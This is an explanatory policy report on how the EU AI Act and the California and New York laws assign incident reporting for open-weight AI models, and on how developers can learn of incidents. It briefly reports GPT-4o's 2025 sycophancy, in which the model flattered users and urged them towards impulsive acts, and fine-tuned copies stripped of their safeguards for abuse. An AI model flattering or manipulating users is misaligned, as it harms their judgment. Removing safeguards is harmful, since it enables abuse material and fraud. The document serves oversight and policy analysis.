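# Incident reporting and corrective action for AI models whose weights are public

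## What changes when a model's weights are published

Incident reporting means telling a public authority when a product has caused serious harm or come close to it. Corrective action is what the maker then does to end the harm or stop it from recurring. Makers of medicines, aircraft and household goods have had such duties for decades, and lawmakers have recently extended them to the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put such models on the EU market to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a similar reporting duty.

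All three laws suit a company that runs its model on its own servers, where it can see how people use the model and quickly change it. A company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download gives up much of its ability to monitor and control the model.

### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

A language model consists of a small amount of program code and a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's output is close to what the developer wants. The finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The file can be small enough to fit on a memory stick. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger of its two models at 116.8 billion weights and 60.8 gibibytes, and a single data-centre graphics processor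 with 80 GB of memory can run it.

With a hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights and users send their questions to its servers. With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the weights. People often loosely call these models "open source". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that most releases leave out the training code and data, and often have restrictive licences. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. After an incident, an outside investigator can examine a published model's internals but usually cannot look up what data it was trained on.

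Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. A hospital can fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, and someone else can fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Quantization, the usual way to compress a model, stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Merging blends the weights of several models into one. A model changed in any of these ways is a derivative, and a person or organisation that makes one and then uses it or passes it on is a downstream modifier. Modifiers can weaken a model's safety training unintentionally. Even training on harmless examples can have this effect, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese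 developer Z.ai.

Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. A clinic can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, researchers can study the model's internals, and speakers of languages that large firms neglect can build their own versions. Bengio and colleagues write that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

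### One file from developer to user

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and posted it on Hugging Face, the main hosting platform (a site that stores weights for download). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository there takes up 196 GB, about three times the size of the weights, because it holds them in more than one format. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for profit, without telling OpenAI.

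Other companies also distribute the model. Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b* is a second copy on Hugging Face, under the software company's own account. NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b*, in the chipmaker's software catalogue, carries a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. Accenture's *openai/gpt-oss-120b* is the consultancy's listing for the model on its own AI platform. People who lack a suitable machine can use an inference provider, a company that runs published weights on its own servers and sells access. OpenRouter is a marketplace for such access, and OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* shows how much text and how many requests pass through it. OpenAI has to look up those figures like anyone else, because OpenRouter is the one that can count the traffic.

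Once a model's weights are published, other people can modify and redistribute them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. In the last of those years, three groups that mainly convert and compress other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads. Many users therefore get their copy from someone other than the developer. People also modify the derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the descendants of one IBM language model. Eighteen models derive from it directly, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen compressed. Counting later generations, it has 146 descendants, many of them from open source developers. The family, including the original, spans five generations.

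A customer who types a question into an insurer's help window may be using a model that OpenAI trained, a consultancy fine-tuned on insurance documents, a volunteer compressed, and an inference provider runs. If the answer does harm, the customer will complain to the insurer, because the window shows the insurer's logo.

### Watch, report, correct

Duties that apply after a product reaches the market follow a common pattern. Suppose, for example, that a company sells a blood-pressure tablet and doctors report that some patients are fainting. Every case can be traced, by the batch number on the box, to one week's production, in which the tablets contain too much of the drug. The company reports this to the medicines regulator, stops supplying the batch (a withdrawal), and asks pharmacies and patients to return the boxes they have (a recall).

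The company watched, reported and corrected, and each step depended on something it could take for granted. To watch a product, a maker has to see it in use, or at least hear from people who do. A useful report requires being able to identify the product and its version. To correct a problem fully, the maker has to be able to take the product back. Publishing a model's weights weakens all three assumptions, though not equally.

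The first change is in what the developer can see. The developer of a hosted model handles every request, and can check who its customers are, look for misuse and enforce its rules (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Even so, the developer has only a narrow view of what customers finally do with the output, according to Tse and colleagues. But a downloaded copy on a private machine sends the developer nothing, and nobody can observe all the copies from one central point.

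Some use of a model can still be observed after its weights are published, though mostly by companies other than the developer. Inference providers and application makers can observe their own users, so evidence of an incident may well exist at a company that has no duty to share it with the developer. A developer that also hosts its own model can still observe the users it serves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, sold subscriptions to the model in July 2026 before releasing its weights, and Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand forced it to stop taking new subscribers after three days. Publishing the weights would let other organisations serve the people Moonshot could not, but Moonshot would be unable to see how those people used the model.

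Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder to identify which version was involved in an incident. A hosted developer can log which version answered each request, but a published model has no lasting identifier, because anyone can rename the file, compress it, or merge it with another. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 repositories of compressed models and found that only 19 named the release of the compression software used, and none gave the full settings. Without these details, an outsider cannot reliably repeat the compression and check whether the result matches. Tracing a fault to its source matters for assigning blame and for knowing which other models may be affected. If a modifier introduced the fault, the developer's original may be sound, but dozens of derivatives may share a fault that was in the original. Casper and colleagues warn that supply chains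 with so many contributors make it harder to settle who is accountable.

Publishing a model's weights most weakens the developer's ability to take the model back. Withdrawal still works up to a point, since a hosting platform can delete the file, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers. Recall does not work, because someone determined can find a copy that another person has stored or posted elsewhere, and the developer cannot disable it. The developer can publish a repaired version, but it helps only where people choose to install it. Some ways of limiting the harm remain, but none reaches every copy.

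### A rollback and a release

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours and completed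 the reversal some five days after the rollout began.

The two accounts differ on how the problem was found. Casper and colleagues write that external evaluation identified it, while OpenAI credits its own monitoring and its users. OpenAI adds that its formal tests before launch had looked good, although a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. If OpenAI's version is right, the comparison is stronger, because the company relied on seeing the model in use to find the fault and on controlling the servers to fix it.

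gpt-oss-120b followed a little over three months later, and here OpenAI had neither advantage. Its model card warned that attackers could fine-tune the published models to get round their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. Casper and colleagues do not argue that gpt-oss-120b needed reversing. Their point is that nobody could have reversed it.

They put its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. The figure is an undated snapshot, and it may overstate or understate how many people use the model. Some downloads come from software that fetches models automatically. Longpre and colleagues mention a popular program for running models whose routine tests keep downloading an old model that hardly anyone uses. The count can also be too low, because an inference provider may download the file once and serve thousands of people, and OpenAI's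 total leaves out anyone who takes the model from another account or site. Longpre and colleagues call download counts proxies for real use at best. The figure is still good enough to show how hard a recall would be, because even if only a small fraction of those downloads left a lasting copy, there would be far more copies than OpenAI could trace.

### How far open-weight models trail

Published models now trail hosted ones by only months. If they were far weaker, none of this would matter much, because the gravest harms these laws address generally require very capable models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best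 American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and found an average lag of four months since the start of the year.

The lag appears longer for some of the abilities that worry regulators. For cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. A British government institute had estimated four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or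 not, so the longer figure deserves some weight. Even with a lag of eight to ten months, an ability that first appears in a hosted model, behind monitoring and account bans, is available in downloadable weights within a year.

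## Who has to report an incident

Under EU law, a published model's developer, someone who modifies it, a company that builds a product on it, or an organisation that uses the product may have to report an incident. These duties come from different articles and apply from different dates. In California and New York, only the developer has to report.

### The developer's duty in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act places the main reporting duty on providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must track and document serious incidents, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities.

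A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for payment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading the weights to a public repository as placing the model on the market. The developer that uploads them is the provider, even if another company hosts the repository. When a consortium releases a model, its coordinator is usually the provider. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

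A model includes any work done on it after the main training run by the developer or by others on the developer's behalf. The developer therefore remains responsible for official fine-tuned or compressed versions.

The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that its model does not belong in the category. Open-weight developers have some basis for arguing this, because the category covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the best open-weight models trail by months. But the provider has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission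 also considers test scores and how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, and it does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out. A model that trails the most advanced ones by three months would probably still fall in the category.

Publishing a model's weights under an open-source licence does not remove the duty to report incidents. Of the obligations relevant here, the Act exempts open-source providers from only three: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk get no exemption and must meet all three. The exemption exists because publishing the weights, the architecture and information on use already makes a model fairly transparent. That reasoning does not extend to incidents, which happen after release and are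 not recorded in the published files. Article 55 does not apply to models without systemic risk, whether they are open-weight or hosted.

The Act also applies to developers outside the EU, because Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Before publishing a model with systemic risk, a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation available and answers requests from the AI Office. The AI Office may write to the representative instead of the provider, but the duty to report incidents stays with the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations must end the arrangement and tell the AI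 Office why.

A developer can keep its model off the EU market by clearly stating that the model may not be distributed or used there. If another company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would then have to report incidents involving the model, even though it did not train it.

### When the duties apply

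The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, request corrective measures and impose fines. The duties were already binding during the first year, so a provider that ignored a serious incident in March 2026 was in breach.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model's market date is the day the developer first made it available in the EU, and uploading a new copy to another hosting platform does not change that date. The European Commission applies this transition period to a model's whole lifecycle, so later versions that the developer builds on the same main training run appear to have the same deadline.

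The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many duties for high-risk systems but changed none of these dates. In Article 113, which sets the start dates, it rewrote the points on prohibited practices and high-risk systems but not the one on general-purpose models. It also amended Article 111, which governs products already on the market, but not the paragraph that contains the August 2027 date.

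### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most people who change a published model take on no duty under Article 55. In the European Commission's view, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is one third of the computing used to train the original model.

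Suppose the original model took 3×10^25 operations to train. A third of that is 10^25, so a company that uses 2×10^25 operations for further training becomes a provider, and one that uses 10^22 does not. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 300 billion weights would reach 3×10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. A hospital that fine-tuned all the model's weights on 100 million tokens of its notes would use 1.8×10^20 operations, about 1/55,000 of the threshold. It would need about 5.6 trillion tokens, a third of the original training data, to become a provider.

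The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach that level today. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

A modifier may not know how much computing the original model's training took, because the developer may have published the weights without disclosing the amount of training data. If the modifier cannot estimate the figure, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3×10^24) for an original with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for other general-purpose models. In the example above, the fixed threshold is a third of the one that would apply if the modifier knew the original figure. Developers can prevent this problem by publishing their training compute.

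The test of how much computing a modification used is poorly suited to merging. Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no computing, but the European Commission counts the computing used to train both models toward the merged model's total. Its guidelines leave unclear whether training the second model also counts as computing used for the modification. If it does, a volunteer could become a provider by merging two large models on a single machine.

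A more serious weakness is that compute measures the size of a change, not its danger. A light fine-tune that removes a model's refusals may increase its risk far more than extensive extra training on legal documents. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could in principle decide that a light but dangerous fine-tune has created a new model with a new provider. But its FAQ ties the change of role specifically to the one-third line, which suggests that the Commission does not intend to do this. The advantage of a compute test is that modifiers can apply it themselves, whereas a test based on danger would require thousands of them to evaluate their models first.

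One of the Commission's reasons for the line is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the systemic risk. This implies, though the guidelines do not state it outright, that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The original provider may therefore still have to report an incident involving a lightly fine-tuned copy, even if it has never heard of the copy.

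A modifier that does cross the line with a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties for the result. The European Commission presumes that the modified model is as capable as the original, so the modifier must:

- notify the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk;
- evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- protect the model against cyberattack and theft;
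- track, document and report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c).

Some of a modifier's other obligations are narrower, because its technical documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the modification. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint its own representative.

If the original model did not carry systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the one-third threshold normally takes on the documentation and copyright duties but does not have to report incidents. The exception is when the modification brings the total training compute above 10^25 operations. For example, adding 4×10^24 operations to a model trained with 9×10^24 brings the total to 1.3×10^25, so the new model's provider must report incidents.

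The original developer's duties for its own model continue in every case. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the modifier and the original provider may both have to comply.

### Companies that build or use high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules. The provider is the company that puts its name on the product, even if it downloaded the model from someone else. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reports are meant to give early warning of harm and make providers accountable.

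High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. For these devices, *Article 73* limits reporting to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because the medical device rules already cover injuries.

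A company that makes both the model and the system generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The European Union added this rule in the Omnibus, with exceptions that include Annex I products. A recruitment firm that builds a high-risk hiring tool on someone else's open-weight model would still report to a national authority.

The Act calls an organisation that uses a high-risk system in its work a deployer. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the system's provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duty itself.

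The developer of the underlying model is not on that list. A hospital tells the company that sold it the system, and Article 26 does not require either of them to tell the developer. Article 25(4) will require the system's provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier must give. The European Union exempts open-source suppliers of tools and components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how the provider and developer would reach such an agreement when the provider downloaded the model without contacting the developer.

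The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 25 and 26, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, and its general start date of 2 August 2026 has passed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, the Omnibus brought the reporting duty forward for some Annex I products.

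Article 73 may have little practical effect yet. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The European Union also amended Article 111(2) so that the Act covers a high-risk system on the market before the postponed dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means a company that releases a hiring tool in 2026 and never redesigns it might never have to report an incident involving that tool under Article 73. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Digital Policy Alert nevertheless lists the duty as in force for Annex I products, and system providers would be wise to prepare as though it applies.

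### California and New York

The two American laws also use training compute as their threshold, but set it ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can be adapted to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Since 1 January 2026, every frontier developer has had to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. "Large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have further duties.

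The law covers open-weight models because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, but the threshold excludes many of them. The model in the earlier example, with 3×10^25 operations, counts as a systemic-risk model in the EU but is not a frontier model in either state.

A person who fine-tunes a frontier model does not appear to become a frontier developer under California law. The original training and later fine-tuning both count toward the computing power that makes a model a frontier model, but whether a person is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power that person has used, or intends to use, to train it. If the original training took 2×10^26 operations and the modifier adds 10^21, the result is still a frontier model, but the modifier has used only a hundred-thousandth of the 10^26-operation threshold.

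One could also read the law as assigning the whole total to anyone who modifies a model, because the count includes the original training. Every hobbyist who fine-tuned a frontier model would then be a frontier developer with a duty to report incidents. That result is hard to reconcile with the Legislature's stated wish, in its findings, to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The more natural reading still leaves a gap. If one company publishes a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2×10^25, the result has taken 1.1×10^26 operations and is a frontier model. Neither company has used 10^26, so apparently neither is a frontier developer and nobody has to report.

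Frontier developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving their lesser models, according to California's codified text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. This would apply to a company that keeps its strongest models on its own servers and publishes the weights of a smaller one. Members of the public can file reports too, so inference providers, modifiers and smaller developers can tell the state what they have seen.

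New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original text, uses the same threshold and definition of a frontier developer, so the same argument about small fine-tuners applies. Every frontier developer has to report incidents to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to report. The law covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but a widely downloaded model will easily meet that condition. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when doing academic research on AI. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents, but the law has no provision inviting reports on lesser models.

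### Four cases

The table covers a case in which the original developer trained an open-weight model with 3×10^26 operations and the model is available in the EU, California and New York. At that size, the EU's one-third threshold and the American threshold are both 10^26 operations. The table applies only if the event is serious enough to report under the relevant law, the transition period to August 2027 does not apply, and New York's law has taken effect.

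| Case | EU duty for the model | EU duty for the system | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inference provider runs an unmodified copy | The original developer reports to the AI Office. | None, unless someone builds a high-risk system on the copy. | The original developer reports. The inference provider may do so as a member of the public. |
| A modifier fine-tunes the model with 10^21 operations | The duty probably stays with the original developer. The modifier is far below the line. | None, unless the result is part of a high-risk system. | The original developer reports if the incident concerns its model. The modifier does not appear to be a frontier developer. |
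| A company retrains the model with 1.2×10^26 operations | The company reports as provider of the new model. The original developer remains responsible for the original. | None, unless the result is part of a high-risk system. | The company reports as a frontier developer. The original developer remains responsible for the original. |
| A hospital uses a vendor's high-risk medical device built on an unmodified copy | The original developer reports if the model led to the incident. | The vendor reports fundamental-rights breaches under Article 73, formally since 2 August 2026. The hospital must inform the vendor from 2 August 2028. | The original developer reports. The vendor and the hospital have no duty. |

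## How a developer learns of incidents it cannot see

The original developer often has to report incidents that happened on someone else's machine. It has no records from the copies other people run, so what it learns depends on how thoroughly it searches for incidents and on who chooses to tell it about them.

### How hard the law makes a developer look

The duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to keep track of serious incidents implies some effort to find out about them, but the Act does not say how much. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) provides the detail, setting out one way to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that signs the Code commits to its measures, though signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must meet the duty another way.

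Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release, mainly to check whether a model's risks are still acceptable. It gives eleven examples of how to do this, including collecting user feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels, paying outsiders who find flaws, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of use. Most of the eleven work for a model whose weights are public, but a developer can log inputs and outputs only for the copies it runs itself. Another example, monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, is meant for models whose weights are not public.

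Signatories only have to "take into account" these examples, so a developer could consider all eleven and adopt three, but it would still have to show that its monitoring was appropriate. The measure does require a developer that builds its own products on the model to monitor the model in those products.

Measure 9.1 deals specifically with serious incidents. Signatories again have to consider the methods in Measure 3.5, but they also commit to reviewing outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also commit to making it easier for modifiers, companies that build on the model, users and others to report incidents to the developer or directly to the authorities. A developer can do both without access to the machine running the model.

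The *Code of Practice* does not say how often to carry out the review or which countries and languages it should cover. A developer whose model is popular in Poland could read only English-language news and argue that it had reviewed media reports. That argument would be weak if Polish newspapers had covered the incident for weeks, but the measure does not rule it out in advance.

California and New York require less. Both states make large frontier developers publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents, but neither requires them to search for incidents. A large developer could write that it relies on messages from users, and it would then have to follow that framework. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not have to explain how they look for them.

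### What developers do in practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, is the best recent survey of monitoring. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The problems it catalogues include organisations' struggle to capture the downstream effects of open-weight models, along with more general complaints about missing standards, high costs and companies that do not share information.

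Much of this evidence consists of anonymous remarks by workshop participants, so it shows what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how often monitoring fails. One participant said that many organisations do not check whether people have fine-tuned their models to produce child sexual abuse material. Others pointed to a lack of incentives to report incidents.

Developers' public commitments tend to be brief. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for information on serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. The companies may have had unpublished internal procedures. The institute did find regular public reports on misuse from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta published quarterly reports about abuse of its social platforms, but none about its frontier models.

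Meta, which publishes model weights, returned to open models in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). It has also replaced its safety framework and states that the new standards apply to both open and hosted releases. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta identifies incidents "from both internal and external sources" and reports critical ones "as appropriate". It also promises to update a model's published risk report promptly after a major incident.

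The same promise applies when a model moves from closed to open release, so Meta accepts that publishing weights can change the risk. Tse and colleagues go further, citing the framework as an example of developers acknowledging that monitoring of open-weight models remains underdeveloped. The framework points out that outsiders can inspect a published model. Such inspection can reveal what the model is able to do, but Meta cannot learn from it how people have used their copies.

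The Chinese developer Z.ai reported more specific arrangements to the Future of Life Institute: a written emergency plan with a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. It also said it could roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours. The rollback would not reach downloaded copies, but the duty roster would still help because reports about those copies can arrive at any hour.

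### Reports from users

The simplest way for a developer to learn of incidents is to provide a reporting form, which can bring in an account within hours, including details that never reach the press. The form works best when the person affected knows which model they were using. For example, a customer who uses an insurer's help window without knowing which model runs it will complain to the insurer. The developer then hears of the incident only if the insurer passes the complaint on, perhaps through the consultancy that supplied the software.

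Forms also attract an unrepresentative sample. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic feedback requests unless they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that people may not report if the process is burdensome or they do not know it exists. A developer cannot conclude much from receiving few reports, particularly if the only link to the form is on its own website and most users get the model elsewhere. It could put the link in the documentation distributed with the weights, although someone who modifies the model can leave that documentation out.

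A useful reporting form includes fields for where the person got the model, what the file was called and whether anyone had changed it. Without those details, the developer may have a credible account of harm but no way to connect the harm to its own model.

Bug bounties pay people for finding flaws, which attracts those with more technical knowledge. Bounties can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. But a bounty hunter usually shows only that a model could cause harm under certain conditions, so the developer still has to find out whether anyone has used the flaw. Bounties are also a poor way to hear from victims, who may have no idea how the model went wrong.

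### Inference providers and hosting platforms

An inference provider is much better placed than the developer to detect an incident, because it may have the prompts, the answers, the customer's identity and the exact time. It can notice a customer generating thousands of fraudulent messages as it happens. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and technical skill to run. Many users of these models therefore probably depend on inference providers, so the providers are likely to see a larger share of the use of a very large model than of a small compressed one that fits on a laptop.

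Getting this information to the developer is harder. An earlier transparency study quoted by Rao and colleagues found that developers do not know how people use their models unless the companies deploying them monitor use and share what they learn. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may promise privacy. An inference provider also has little commercial reason to tell a developer that one of the provider's customers caused harm.

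An inference provider could notify the developer of an incident without sharing the conversation logs. If the provider reported which model file it was running, when the incident happened and what kind of harm followed, the developer would have enough to begin an inquiry. A developer can ask the larger providers for such notices, but a licence like Apache 2.0 does not require them to agree.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for the state's governor, proposes tracking the impact of open models through the companies that distribute them. Hosting platforms could publish download figures, and inference providers could publish the number of queries or users. The report cites a transparency index in which developers scored an average of 15% for information on downstream impact. Regular figures would help a developer decide where to look for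 incidents, though they would not reveal one by themselves. For instance, if most of a model's traffic suddenly came from one country, the developer could search that country's news.

Hosting platforms see less of how a model is used than inference providers do. They know who uploaded a derivative and how many downloads it has had, and they receive complaints about it, but they know no more than the developer about what happens after a download. Their notices are therefore much more useful for finding dangerous derivatives than for finding the harm those derivatives cause.

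### Searching for dangerous derivatives

A developer can also search the platforms itself by listing the models whose pages name its own model as the starting point, reading their descriptions and testing the ones that look suspicious. Some people who modify models advertise that they have removed the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

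Looking for modified versions of a model is one of the few methods that can work before an incident. Tse and colleagues explain that removing safeguards well may take a skilled team, but the team can then publish the result for anyone to download. A developer that finds the modified model in its first week may be able to warn the platform while only a few dozen people have it. If nobody finds it, the harm can be serious. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

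The number of models makes screening them difficult. Suppose a model has 5,000 public derivatives, and modifiers have deliberately removed the safeguards from 100 of them. An automated test that finds 95% of those 100 but wrongly flags 4% of the other 4,900 will produce 95 correct alarms and 196 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be wrong. Someone has to check all 291 while new derivatives keep appearing.

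Real derivatives are harder to test than this example suggests, because they differ in design and some show dangerous abilities only after further training. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem, and note that even platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find models that break their rules.

A search of public pages also misses anything that people keep private, post on an obscure site or upload without naming the original. Fingerprints and watermarks can help identify unnamed copies, but they cannot find a file on a private computer. A developer that finds a dangerous derivative has not yet found an incident, but it can search for the derivative's name in forums, police reports and malware, which may turn one up.

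### The developer's own hosted service

A developer that also sells access to its model can infer from the abuse it sees there how people are probably misusing downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues recommend this indirect monitoring, and suggest also drawing on abuse seen on comparable proprietary models.

A developer that monitors a hosted model can detect some abuse as it happens and can gather detailed evidence. The Future of Life Institute lists a series of reports by OpenAI, beginning in February 2024, on accounts that OpenAI banned for activities such as phishing, malware development and influence campaigns. If criminals use a hosted model to write convincing phishing emails in Romanian, they can probably do the same with a published model of similar ability.

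A developer that finds no attempts to design a biological weapon on its own hosted service has learned very little about how copies of the model are used elsewhere. People who want to avoid monitoring have a good reason to download the model, so the worst misuse may never appear on the hosted service. The hosted version may also have filters that the published version lacks, or refuse requests that a fine-tuned copy accepts. When the developer does find a new kind of abuse on its service, it has a strong reason to look for it elsewhere.

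Measure 3.5 already requires signatories to monitor the model in their own products, so using the results in this way takes little extra work. A developer that only publishes weights has no such product to monitor, but it could ask a company that hosts the model to share general patterns of abuse without identifying customers.

### Security firms and national agencies

Some misuse is discovered when someone investigates the damage. After a break-in, a security firm may find malware, stolen passwords or the attacker's own notes, and occasionally a model file or a script containing a model's name. This is strong evidence that the developer could hardly obtain alone. But it usually arrives after the damage is done, and the firm's client may want to keep the attack secret.

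The evidence left by an attack often doesn't show which model the attacker used. A phishing email, for example, looks much the same whichever model wrote it. If the attacker used a hosted model, its developer may find a matching account in its records, but there is no such account for a downloaded model. Many organisations may not recognise that an attack involved AI because their security teams lack the expertise, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

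In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned about attackers using cheap open models. The warning concerns every developer of such models, but a general warning may not identify a developer or an incident, and dozens of models could fit the description. A developer could not file a useful report from such a warning, because it would not know the victim or the date and would have no evidence that its own model was involved.

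The warning is still worth investigating. A developer could check its hosted service for the same techniques, search for derivatives advertised for hacking, and ask security firms whether they have recovered any model names. A recovered name would give the developer a lead to a specific incident. If no firm has one, the developer can record what it checked and when.

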